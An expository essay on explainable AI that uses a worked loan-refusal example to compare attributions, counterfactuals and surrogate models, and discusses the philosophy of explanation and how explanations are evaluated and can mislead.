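# What makes an explanation of a machine-learning decision good, and when it misleads

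## A refused loan and the kinds of explanation it can be given

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output using a rule that a computer worked out from past examples. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse. Many of these models are too complicated for even their builders to read. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make their outputs understandable. Researchers were interested in this before today's models existed. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A model learned from data usually has no such rules to list.

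People mostly get a post hoc explanation instead, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe post hoc methods that explain one output at a time as the most prominent way to get an explanation at present. These methods are common in finance. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 respondents, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of the firms already using AI used some explainability method, and more than half used three or more.

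Whether these explanations are good depends on what one wants from an explanation, and people disagree about that. An invented case, small enough to work by hand, shows where the disagreement starts.

### Ana's application

Ana applies for a loan. Her income is 30 and her debt is 12, both in thousands, and she lives in a postcode that the lender has flagged as risky. The lender's model computes a score:

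score = income − debt − 10 if the postcode is flagged − a further 15 if debt exceeds 20

An applicant needs at least 15 points for approval. Ana's debt is too small to trigger the last penalty, so she has 30 − 12 − 10 = 8 points, and the lender turns her down. She is the decision subject, the term for the person the system decides about. Suppose the lender sends her an explanation but doesn't reveal the rule.

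Philosophers of science split an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the statement of what needs explaining, here that the lender refused Ana's application. The explanans is whatever one offers to explain it. The terms come from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim on scientific explanation, and Mittelstadt applies them to machine learning in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. They fit a lender's letter well enough, and the lender could give Ana at least three quite different explanantia for the same refusal.

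### A feature attribution

A feature attribution assigns each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output relative to a point of comparison. Here, the comparison is an approved applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 8 and an unflagged postcode.

| | Ana | Approved applicant | Effect on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Postcode | flagged | not flagged | −10 |
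| Score | 8 | 27 | −19 |

The three effects add up to the whole gap between the two scores. Ana learns that all three facts counted against her and that the postcode counted more than the other two combined.

However, the list depends heavily on whom Ana is compared with. An applicant with an income of 29, a debt of 14 and an unflagged postcode would only just get through, with a score of exactly 15. Compared with that applicant, Ana gets +1 for her income, +2 for her debt and −10 for her postcode. Her finances are slightly better, and only her postcode counts against her. Both lists are correct for the same Ana and the same rule, and they differ because they compare her with different applicants.

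Lenders in the United States face this choice. A lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons, and the official commentary on the regulation, which the Federal Reserve publishes, accepts more than one way of selecting them. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. If the average applicant resembled the one in the table and the barely successful ones resembled the second, Ana's lender could apparently list three reasons or one and comply either way. It could also leave out the numbers, because the commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The lender could give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

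### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Ana has three simple ones, each enough by itself:

- With an income of 37, she would have scored 15 and got the loan.
- With a debt of 5, she would have scored 15 and got the loan.
- With an unflagged postcode, she would have scored 18 and got the loan.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give statements like these to everyone who is subject to an automated decision. Their example is also a refused loan, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. Part of the appeal is that the lender's letter doesn't have to describe how the model works, and the applicant doesn't have to understand it.

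Many more than three changes would bring Ana to 15. An income of 33 with a debt of 8 would do it, as would many other combinations. Wachter and colleagues hold that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible, and they call the result the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy. But this requires a way to measure closeness. Seven thousand more in income and seven thousand less in debt are equal changes in money, but one may be harder for Ana than the other, and there is no obvious way to compare either with a change of postcode. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change, will often be more useful to that person than the single closest one.

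The definition has two limits. Each statement holds everything else fixed, although moving to another postcode might well bring a higher rent or a different job. The statements also describe only the model. "With an income of 37 you would have been approved" is true because of how the lender computes the score, and it would remain true even if income had no bearing on whether people repay.

### A surrogate model

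A surrogate model is a simple model built to imitate a complex one, either for all inputs or only for those close to a particular case. A surrogate for applications similar to Ana's might add one point for each thousand of income and subtract one for each thousand of debt.

Ana is seven points short, so she could earn four thousand more and pay off three thousand of debt, or split the seven however suits her. No single counterfactual gives her that choice. The surrogate is also exactly right about the effect of a change in income or debt for anyone in her postcode with a debt of 20 or less.

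The surrogate becomes inaccurate beyond that range. Suppose Ana borrows ten thousand elsewhere and her debt rises to 22 thousand. The surrogate gives her a score of −2, but her real score is −17 because an extra penalty applies to large debts, and the surrogate omits it. The surrogate may also omit the postcode. If the lender fitted it only to applicants from Ana's postcode, they all have the same ten-point deduction, so the deduction becomes part of the surrogate's constant.

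A surrogate's fidelity is the rate at which its outputs agree with the original model's. Ana's surrogate has high fidelity for cases close to hers and poor fidelity for people with large debts. Mittelstadt suggests thinking of a surrogate as a tool for drawing explanatory statements about the original model, although computer scientists often call the surrogate itself the explanation.

### Models nobody can read

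When Ana's rule is known, all of this can be worked out by subtraction. But lenders' actual models are often ensembles of decision trees, which combine the outputs of many small branching rules. Gradient boosting, which builds such ensembles, was the most common model type in the Bank of England survey, at 32% of all reported uses of AI. Lenders use these models because they are accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, summarises a decade of comparisons in which tree ensembles beat both single models and neural networks on typical credit data. Their lead over logistic regression, an older method based on a weighted sum of the inputs, was material but not overwhelming.

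Nobody can work out an attribution or a counterfactual by reading hundreds of decision trees, so the common methods treat the model as a black box. They feed it inputs and record the outputs.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds local surrogates. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs each through the model, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, balancing accuracy near the case against simplicity. With 5,000 altered copies and a random forest of 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop. The user sees the weights in this sum, so LIME provides both a surrogate and something very like a feature attribution.

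SHAP produces feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the output one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, and then bring in the applicant's actual inputs one at a time, noting how far the expected output moves at each step. The result has the form

output = base value + effect of input 1 + effect of input 2 + …

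The difficulty is that the order can matter. Alter Ana's rule so that the lender deducts the ten postcode points only from people whose debt is above 10. Ana still scores 8 and the approved applicant in the table still scores 27. Now turn that applicant into Ana step by step. If the debt changes first, it costs 4 points and the postcode then costs 10. If the postcode changes first, it costs nothing, since the debt is still only 8, and the debt then costs 14. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders, which gives −9 for debt and −5 for postcode. (Under Ana's original rule each input has its own separate effect, and the order makes no difference.)

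This averaging comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions of this additive form, it is the only one that meets all three of these conditions: the numbers add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Exact averages take a lot of computation, since 20 inputs already make about a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate them from samples or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

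To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision. The search usually relies on rules of thumb, so Günther and colleagues point out that it may stop at a change that reverses the decision but isn't the smallest. "With an income of 50 you would have been approved" is true of Ana, but it would lead her to aim for an income thirteen thousand higher than she needs.

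The applicant may never see any of this in raw form. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes institutions experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into plain prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers.

### One decision or the whole model

The attribution, the counterfactuals and the surrogate in Ana's letter are all local explanations because they concern one output, or the model's behaviour close to one case. A global explanation covers the whole model. For Ana's lender, a global surrogate might be "income minus debt, minus 10 in a flagged postcode", which is right for everyone except people with debts over 20.

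It is hard to build a global explanation from local ones. Ana's letter gives no sign of the penalty for large debts, and the lender could send equally accurate letters to a thousand other applicants with modest debts without revealing it. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about LIME, noting that an input that matters a lot across the whole model may not matter near a given case, and vice versa.

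A lender can also avoid post hoc explanation by using a model simple enough to read. Ana's rule is one such model and resembles the traditional credit scorecard. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes how these scorecards sort each characteristic of an applicant into bands so that people can follow and review the result. Researchers now have methods for learning short scoring rules of this kind from data, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." That is surely right for a developer checking the lender's arithmetic.

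It is less clearly right for Ana. A readable model guarantees accurate material for an explanation, so if the lender sent her the full rule, she could work out every attribution and counterfactual above, and many others. She would still have to decide which of them explained her refusal.

### Which explanation is best?

Every explanation in Ana's letter is true, though the surrogate is true only within its range, so checking them against the rule can't show which is best. But they could affect her very differently. If the letter contains only the income counterfactual, she may spend a year working towards a raise without finding out that the same application from another postcode would have passed with three points to spare. If it contains only the attribution, she learns about the postcode and may want to complain, but without the pass mark she can't tell how much debt to pay off. The surrogate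 helps her plan, but it could badly mislead her if she takes out another loan.

These explanations also explain different things. The attribution explains the 19-point gap between Ana and one particular stranger. The counterfactuals concern the threshold between refusal and approval, and the surrogate concerns how the score changes with income and debt. Someone who asks "Why did the lender refuse me?" could be asking for any of these.

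Which explanation of Ana's refusal is best depends on the standard used to judge it, even for a rule with only four terms. Some people would judge an explanation by how accurately and completely it reports what the model did. Others would accept some falsehood, such as the surrogate's straight line, if it made the important part easier to see. Another standard is whether the explanation tells Ana what she wanted to know, and another is whether the letter gives her anything she could use to challenge the lender.

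## The act of explaining and the explanation it produces

The word "explanation" can mean the act of explaining or what the explainer says, which philosophers call the process–product ambiguity. Ana might complain that the lender's explanation was rushed, meaning how an employee gave it, or that it was false, meaning what the employee told her. Ruben (1990), in *Explaining Explanation*, compares the ambiguity with the sentence "I saw the destruction at Rotterdam", whose speaker may have watched the destruction happen or only seen the ruins.

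Ruben uses some questions from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger to tell the two senses apart. We can ask how long an act of explaining took, for whose benefit someone gave it, and whether anything interrupted it. Those questions don't make sense for an explanatory product, which is the information itself, but we can ask whether anyone knows it, who thought of it first, and whether it is very complicated. For example, a phone call to Ana might last ten minutes, but the information that her postcode lowered her score by ten points has no duration, and possibly nobody at the lender has worked it out yet.

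### Starting from the information

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel accepts that explaining something to a person means making that person understand it. So an account that explains a fact to one person may fail to explain it to another, who finds it unintelligible or irrelevant to what puzzles them. But Hempel wanted a concept of scientific explanation that didn't mention persons, and he took mathematical proof as his model. A beginner may accept a faulty argument or fail to understand a sound proof, but mathematicians still have a concept of proof on which an argument either proves a theorem or doesn't, whoever reads it. Hempel tried to define explanation in the same way, as an argument from laws of nature.

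Hempel illustrates the gap between the two concepts with a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television was directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut the heating off. Pointing this out was enough to explain the cold to the man. He may have known how thermostats work and filled in the rest, or he may have been satisfied without knowing. So for Hempel, a person's acceptance of an explanation doesn't show that it contains everything an explanation logically needs.

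Ruben finds the same approach in Plato, Aristotle and Mill, and he shares it. They ask, in his words, "what information has to be conveyed in order to have explained something?" On this approach, one could determine before anyone posted the letter whether it explains why the lender refused Ana.

### Starting from the act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein begins with the act of explaining and holds that nobody can understand or evaluate the resulting explanation without referring to that act. According to his definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, a speaker explains something by uttering certain words only if she intends them to make it understandable. She must also intend them to do this by getting her listener to know that they express a correct answer to the question.

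The definition concerns what the speaker is trying to do, so she can explain something without being understood. Achinstein also counts answers to who, what, when and where questions as explanations, along with answers to why-questions. Whether an answer is suitable depends on what he calls instructions, which the questioner often leaves unstated. Someone who asks why the power has gone out at home usually wants it back on, so an answer in terms of Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, would not help.

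On this view, a lender that sends Ana an accurate letter only to satisfy a regulator, without caring whether she understands it, hasn't explained anything to her. SHAP hasn't either, since a program that averages over orderings presumably intends nothing. Someone at the lender has to use its numbers to make the refusal understandable.

Achinstein also makes the act part of the product, defining an explanation as an ordered pair of a proposition and a type of act. Ruben illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who supposedly fiddled while Rome burned. The explanation might be the proposition that Nero fiddled because he was happy seeing Rome burn, paired with the act type "explaining why Nero fiddled".

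Achinstein adds the act type because people can use the same words to do different things. Someone who makes a statement about Nero may be explaining his behaviour or criticising it. Achinstein assumes that a speaker's product is an explanation only if she was explaining, and a criticism only if she was criticising. So if one person only explains and another uses the same words only to criticise, their products must differ even though the information is identical. A product must therefore contain something besides information.

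Ruben replies that the assumption already contains the conclusion, and he sees no good reason to accept it. Someone who is only criticising Nero may still convey information that explains what Nero did. Explanations could exist even if nobody had ever explained anything. Perhaps people call the information an explanation only when it comes from an act of explaining, just as they call Venus the Evening Star only when it appears in the evening, though it is the same body at other times. He concludes that the information alone is enough to characterise an explanatory product. He leaves open whether one can characterise the act without mentioning the product.

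Ana's case seems to support Ruben. Suppose an auditor writes a memo to the lender saying that it refused her because it took ten points off for her postcode. The auditor is criticising the lender, which already knows how its rule works, and isn't trying to make anything understandable. If Ana got hold of the memo, she would still learn why the lender refused her. It would be strange to say that the memo contained no explanation just because the auditor meant it as criticism.

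Intention matters more when people judge the speaker. In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk describes a joint experiment with Krogulska in which participants read about speakers who gave false explanations, such as an oversimplified account of evolution. Some of the speakers thought the simplification would help their pupils, and others wanted to deceive them. Participants judged the deceivers to be lying to a significantly higher degree, although the explanations were the same. The experiment tested judgments of lying, so it can't settle what an explanation is, but it does show that people can judge the act of explaining differently when the explanation itself doesn't change.

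The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that an utterance can produce beliefs that aren't knowledge, and that Achinstein's theory doesn't separate the acts likely to produce knowledge from the rest. Gaszczyk thinks the definition is wrong to focus on the speaker's intention, because someone who explains properly must put the audience in a position to understand, not just intend to. On that account, a well-meaning adviser who talks over Ana's head would be explaining badly.

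The encyclopedia also suggests that Achinstein may be describing the process of explaining, while traditional theories describe its logic. If so, there is less to disagree about. Mittelstadt thinks that people who design explanations for AI don't need to settle the dispute, but they do have to consider both what information an explanation contains and how it reaches its audience. Mittelstadt quotes the ordered pair from Ruben's book without mentioning that Ruben rejects it.

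### Finding the causes and conveying them

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, credits the psychologist Tania Lombrozo with noting that explanation is both a process and a product. He argues that there are two processes. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out what caused the event and selects some of those causes as the explanation. The selected causes are the product. In the social process, the explainer then passes the explanation on to someone else, usually to give that person enough information to understand the causes.

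Psychologists call identifying causes "attribution", and Miller stresses that it is only part of explaining. The name "feature attribution" fits quite well, because when SHAP gives Ana −5 for income, −4 for debt and −10 for postcode, someone still has to decide which of these to mention and how to tell her.

Miller's division helps locate the fault when an explanation fails. If a search for counterfactuals stops at an income of 50 when 37 would have been enough, the fault is in the finding. If the search finds 37 but the letter omits the postcode, the fault is in the selection. If the letter includes everything but Ana can't follow it, the fault is in the conveying. Some institutions are trying out language models to turn SHAP values into prose. This is part of the conveying, and it could introduce an error into a correct attribution.

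The recipient can introduce errors too. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes an analyst who interprets evidence about a system and gives an account of it to a recipient, who must then interpret that account. The two people have different background knowledge, so they may interpret the same display differently. Suppose Ana's letter includes the line "debt: −4". The analyst means that her debt lowered her score by four points compared with a particular approved applicant. Ana could easily take it to mean that she owes four thousand too much. If she paid off four thousand, she would have 30 − 8 − 10 = 12 points, and the lender would refuse her again.

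This mistake might come to light in a conversation, but it wouldn't in a letter. Miller gives an invented example of a system that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how it counted them, how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and why the animal couldn't be an octopus. Each answer gives the user something new to question. Ana could question the "−4" in the same way if someone were available to answer her.

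### Correct explanations and good ones

Achinstein distinguishes a correct explanation from a good one, and Mittelstadt builds on this distinction. An explanation is correct if the causes it gives are the real ones, but it may still be a bad explanation for someone who finds it too complicated to follow. Philosophers, including Hempel, use "pragmatic" for what depends on the people involved. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein argues that sentences calling something a good explanation are pragmatic in a strong sense.

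Mittelstadt's own terms are causal validity, which is how truthful and complete an explanation is, and meaningfulness, which is how effectively it conveys relevant information to a given audience. Philosophers who put the explanation before the act of explaining would count meaningfulness as a quality of the act of selecting and communicating, whereas pragmatists would count it as a quality of the explanation itself. Mittelstadt thinks both groups can accept the distinction.

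Causal validity combines truth and completeness, and an explanation can be true without being complete. "With an income of 37 you would have been approved" is true, though it omits the postcode and the debt. Ruben calls an explanation partial if it omits some relevant factors and full if it includes them all, and he notes that the same partial explanation may be good in some circumstances and bad in others. The income counterfactual may be all Ana needs if she is about to get a raise, but it is a poor answer if she wants to know whether her address counted against her. A more complete explanation would help her then, but past some point, adding more would probably make the letter harder to use.

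Mittelstadt also sorts the criteria researchers have proposed for good explanations. Those for products include truthfulness, fidelity, a small number of features, and stability, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. Those for processes include interaction, relevance to the person's question, and detail suited to their expertise. The two groups overlap somewhat. He lists novelty with the products, for example, but whether a letter tells Ana anything new depends on what she already knows.

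Some writers define an explanation partly by its audience. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that telling a loan applicant the algorithm's output was "no" gives a reason for the refusal without explaining it, much like telling a child "because I said so". They hold that a reason explains only if it is at least approximately true, is relevant to the purpose of the question, and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. Besold and Uckelman would therefore deny that the lender's answer is an explanation, though Achinstein might call it a correct but bad one. That difference is partly about words, and the answer is inadequate on either view.

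Two things the lender might do for Ana show why an evaluation has to cover both sides. In one, it sends her a printout:

S = I − D − 10·F7 − 15·(D > 20); I = 30, D = 12, F7 = 1; cut-off 15

The printout contains the whole rule, all of Ana's inputs and the pass mark, so every explanation of her refusal is in it. The content is true, but the lender has conveyed it badly, because nobody tells her what the letters stand for and she can't know that F7 is her postcode.

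In the other case, an adviser phones Ana. He has misread "debt: −4" the same way she might have, and he tells her that the lender would have approved her with a debt of 8. He is patient, avoids jargon and asks her to repeat the figure, which she does correctly. The explanation is false, even though he communicated it well.

The printout is easier to fix than the call. The lender would only have to add what the letters stand for, and somebody at a debt charity could then explain the rest to Ana in five minutes. The adviser would have to go back to the model for the right figure, because the one he gave is wrong, and changing his manner wouldn't help. His skill makes things worse, because a muddled call might have left Ana unsure enough to check, but after this one she is confident and starts paying off the wrong amount.

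### Testing the information, the understanding and the result

Researchers have many ways of testing explanations, and most of them would catch only one of these failures. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) proposes sorting the tests by the stage they examine. An explanation method provides information, which is supposed to help someone understand the system, and that understanding is supposed to serve a goal, such as better decisions, justified trust or a check on fairness. The table applies these stages to Ana's case, taking a successful second application as her goal.

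| Stage | Test | Printout | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Compare it with the lender's rule | True and complete | False |
| Understanding | Ask Ana what debt would have been low enough (5) | She can't tell | She answers 8 |
| Goal | See what happens when she applies again | She has no target to aim for | She has 12 points and fails |

Some tests of the information, such as measures of fidelity and completeness, need no human participants. Others are questionnaires that ask people how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying or detailed enough. The two kinds of test could give opposite results for Ana, because the printout would do well on any comparison with the rule, while the phone call would probably do well on the questionnaire. Speith and Langer warn that neither kind shows whether anyone understands the system better.

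Understanding is hard to test by asking people whether they have understood. Some are unwilling to admit that they haven't, and others believe they have until follow-up questions show otherwise. Speith and Langer call this false belief an illusion of understanding. Some researchers measure a model's size instead, assuming that people understand small models better, but there is no agreed limit on size, and some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones.

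It is more informative to ask people questions about the system, such as which inputs matter most or what it will do in a new case. The questions must be about the system, not the explanation. Ana could pass any test on what the adviser said, and would fail only if somebody compared her answer with the rule.

Testing the goal directly measures what people want. But if Ana's second application fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the information was wrong or she misunderstood it. Success can also mislead, because an explanation may increase trust by making an output look justified without helping anyone understand it better. Speith and Langer note that studies of outcomes usually assume any benefit came through understanding, and rarely test this.

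Speith and Langer also used an earlier review to sort existing tests by whether they involve human participants and by which stage they assess: information, understanding or goals. Tests without participants tended to assess information, while those with participants tended to assess understanding and goals. In what they present as a first look at the literature, they found no test of goals without participants. If the pattern holds, a study of the model alone and a study of users alone could both report success while assessing different stages. Speith and Langer conclude that a full assessment needs to cover all three stages.

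### Explaining how the lender built the system

In writing about AI, "process" often has another meaning. A "process-based explanation" describes how an organisation built and governs a system, while an "outcome-based explanation" describes one particular result. In Ana's case, the process is the lender's work on its scoring system, not the act of explaining that work to her. This work is a different thing to explain from the result, but somebody still has to select information about it and convey it, and can do this well or badly.

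Mittelstadt makes a similar distinction. He treats questions about how a model works, or how it produced a certain output, as questions of interpretability. Questions about how people design, test and govern the system are questions of transparency. Someone rated as high risk by a system could ask why it gave that rating, and could also ask which data its developers used and why it is right to use such a system at all.

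In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, published guidance that covers both sides. As Mittelstadt reports it, the guidance distinguishes six kinds of explanation by what they are about:

- the rationale for a decision
- who is responsible for developing, managing and using the system, and how people can seek redress
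- what data went into a decision, and how
- the steps taken to consider fairness
- the steps taken to consider safety and performance
- the steps taken to consider the effects on society

Only the rationale is clearly about a single outcome. Responsibility, safety and social impact are mostly about the lender's conduct. Data can be about either, since the lender could tell Ana which facts about her it used, or where it got the records it built the model from and what gaps those records have.

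An explanation of one side can't replace an explanation of the other. The lender could truthfully tell Ana that a committee reviews its model every year for unfair treatment, and she still wouldn't know that she was seven points short. It could also give her the full calculation of her 8 points without saying who decided to flag her postcode, or on what evidence.

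## The view that an explanation must be true of the model

One view is that the lender owes Ana an explanation of what its model actually did. The explanation can leave a lot out, but it can't be false.

The case for this view is that almost everything else people want from an explanation depends on its being true of the model. Ana can't plan well if the explanation gives her the wrong target, as the adviser's phone call showed. She can't contest the decision by arguing against a reason the lender never used, and a regulator who is told about the wrong inputs will look for discrimination in the wrong place. Ana can also tell when a letter is confusing or irrelevant, but she can't tell that it is false without access to the model. She has to trust the lender to be accurate, which is a good reason to require it.

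### Deriving the refusal from a rule

Much of the philosophy behind this view goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 paper. On their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means concerning laws), to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with the particular facts of the case. Every statement in the deduction must be true, a requirement philosophers call factivity. For Ana, the deduction would be:

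- **Law:** for every applicant, score = income − debt − 10 if the postcode is flagged − a further 15 if debt exceeds 20, and the lender approves exactly those who score at least 15.
- **Conditions:** Ana's income is 30, her debt is 12 and her postcode is flagged.
- **Conclusion:** Ana scores 8 and the lender refuses her.

If an explanation didn't have to be true of the model, it would be easy to produce one. "The lender refuses everyone with an income under 40, and Ana's is 30" entails that the lender refuses Ana, but it doesn't explain the refusal, because the lender has no such rule.

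Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, see a similar deductive pattern in early AI programs such as MYCIN.

However, some true deductions don't explain anything. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) reviews the standard objections. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, one can deduce from Ana's score, debt and postcode that her income is 30, but her score doesn't explain her income. Deductions can also include irrelevant facts. If Ana applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows from the true generalisation that the lender refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday and scores under 15.

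### Causes and what-if questions

Causal accounts exclude such cases by requiring an explanation to give causes. Wesley Salmon wanted explanations to trace the processes and interactions that lead to an event. In Ana's case, these would run from her application form through the lender's computer to the refusal. David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. On his account, "Your postcode lowered your score" would count as an explanation by itself, because it is one true item from that history.

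James Woodward's account is closest to how people study machine-learning models. Woodward holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation needs a generalisation that links changes in the cause to changes in the effect. This generalisation must give the right result for the actual case and for at least one changed case with a different result. For Ana, the generalisation could be "with a debt of 12 and a flagged postcode, the score is income minus 22", which gives a score of 8 for her income of 30 and 15 for an income of 37.

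This account excludes the day of the week, since applying on a Wednesday would have changed nothing. It also gets the direction of causation right, because a different income would change Ana's score, but her income would stay the same if a clerk overwrote the score.

Woodward's account also shows that a bare counterfactual leaves out the generalisation behind it. "With an income of 37 you would have been approved" is true, but Ana has to guess the generalisation. She might conclude that the lender requires an income of 37 from everyone, when an applicant with an income of 29 and an unflagged postcode can be approved. Even this account doesn't require strict truth, since Woodward allows the generalisation to be only approximately true.

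### The complete account behind a partial one

A complete causal account of almost anything would be too long to write. The philosopher Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" containing everything relevant to why an event happened. Real explanations convey parts of it. Mittelstadt describes the text as a benchmark for complete scientific explanations.

The ideal text for Ana's refusal would contain the rule, the pass mark, her details and the arithmetic. It would also go back to the records that the lender learned from and the lender's decision to flag her postcode. "Your postcode cost you ten points" is an extract from this text. The text would not contain the adviser's claim that a debt of 8 would have been enough.

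Supporters of the view can therefore answer a common complaint, that no explanation is complete. Any letter the lender could send Ana would leave something out, but the lender can still choose one that contains only true extracts. The benchmark doesn't determine which extracts she should get.

### Standards for the explanation itself

Researchers have turned the demand for truth into several narrower standards. Truthfulness means that the statements in the explanation are correct, so that if it includes a dependence between debt and score, the score does depend on debt in that way. Fidelity applies to surrogate models. If f is the original model, g is the surrogate and a tester runs both on n cases, then

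fidelity = (number of cases where g and f give the same output) ÷ n

Suppose a tester tries Ana's surrogate on 100 people from her postcode, 90 of whom have debts of 20 or less. The surrogate gives those 90 the right score and the other ten a score 15 points too high, so its fidelity is 90%. If the tester compares decisions instead of scores, fidelity may be higher, because a wrong score doesn't always change the decision. If only four of the ten would pass under the surrogate but fail under the real rule, fidelity is 96% for the whole group and 60% for the ten people with larger debts. A fidelity figure therefore means little without knowing whose cases the tester used and which outputs the tester compared.

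Representativeness is how many of the model's cases an explanation reliably covers. The surrogate covers everyone in Ana's postcode with a modest debt, while the explanation "with an income of 37" covers only people with the same debt and a flagged postcode. Stability requires that similar cases within a single model get similar explanations. Consistency means that an explanation method performs similarly on different models trained on the same data for the same task.

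Stability and consistency can conflict with truth. Two applicants with debts of 20 and 21 are nearly identical, but the lender deducts 15 more points from the second, so true explanations of their scores should differ sharply. Two lenders' models might also approve the same people even though only one model uses postcodes. A method that gave the same explanation for both models would be consistent but wrong about at least one of them. Unstable explanations are a reason to suspect the explanation method, but the model itself may be unstable.

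Schuster and Boge also propose checking whether different explanation methods agree about the same model. They add that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so each method should first give consistent results across related cases. Whether anyone can measure these qualities reliably is a separate problem.

### Why a believable explanation can be unfaithful

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the output. Suppose that everyone in a flagged postcode rents and everyone else owns a home. A surrogate that took off ten points for renting, instead of for living in that postcode, would match the lender's model for every applicant. But the model doesn't use housing status, so if Ana bought her flat, the lender would still take off the ten points.

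Ana would probably believe the renting explanation, since she may well think that lenders prefer homeowners. An explanation is plausible when it fits what the reader already believes, but what Ana believes about lenders in general may not be true of this one. She might find the true explanation less likely, because losing ten points for an address seems odd.

Rudin (2018) gives a more serious example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a surrogate that used race could imitate such a model quite accurately. Its explanations, such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would misdescribe the model's calculation. Rudin thinks the news organisation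 ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history.

Conversely, an explanation can report an input that the model really uses but that makes no sense to the reader. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship to what a model predicts but still improve its predictions, for instance by helping it correct for noise in another input. Explanation methods often highlight these variables, which confuses users.

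### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin concludes that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop relying on post hoc explanations for important decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, it would equal the first, and nobody would need the original.
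3. A simpler model must therefore differ from the original somewhere. In Rudin's words, "Explanations must be wrong."
4. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People can't tell which ones, so they can't trust the explanations or the black box.
5. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes, and it usually costs little or no accuracy.
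6. So people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

The argument is convincing for surrogates that are meant to cover the whole model, but less so for other explanations. A counterfactual, for example, doesn't imitate the model. "With an income of 37 you would have been approved" is true, though it contains far less than the lender's rule. A surrogate can also be exactly right within a stated range, as Ana's is for debts of 20 or less. An explanation that is simpler than the model is incomplete, but it is false only if it is presented as covering more than it does.

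Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may leave out so much that they explain nothing. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output. For a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image affected the output, but they don't show why the network assigned one label rather than the other.

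A 10% error rate justifies a complete loss of trust only if nobody can find the errors. The lender can find some of them. To check the income counterfactual, it only has to run Ana's application again with an income of 37. Ana can't do this, so Rudin's worry applies to her much more than to the lender.

A model also has to be readable in practice, which is partly a matter of degree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that a person could work through from start to finish, such as small decision trees, from models that can only be inspected part by part. The paper's second group includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a curve for each input and adds up the results. Someone could look at Ana's debt on one curve and her income on another, but might struggle to keep thirty curves in mind.

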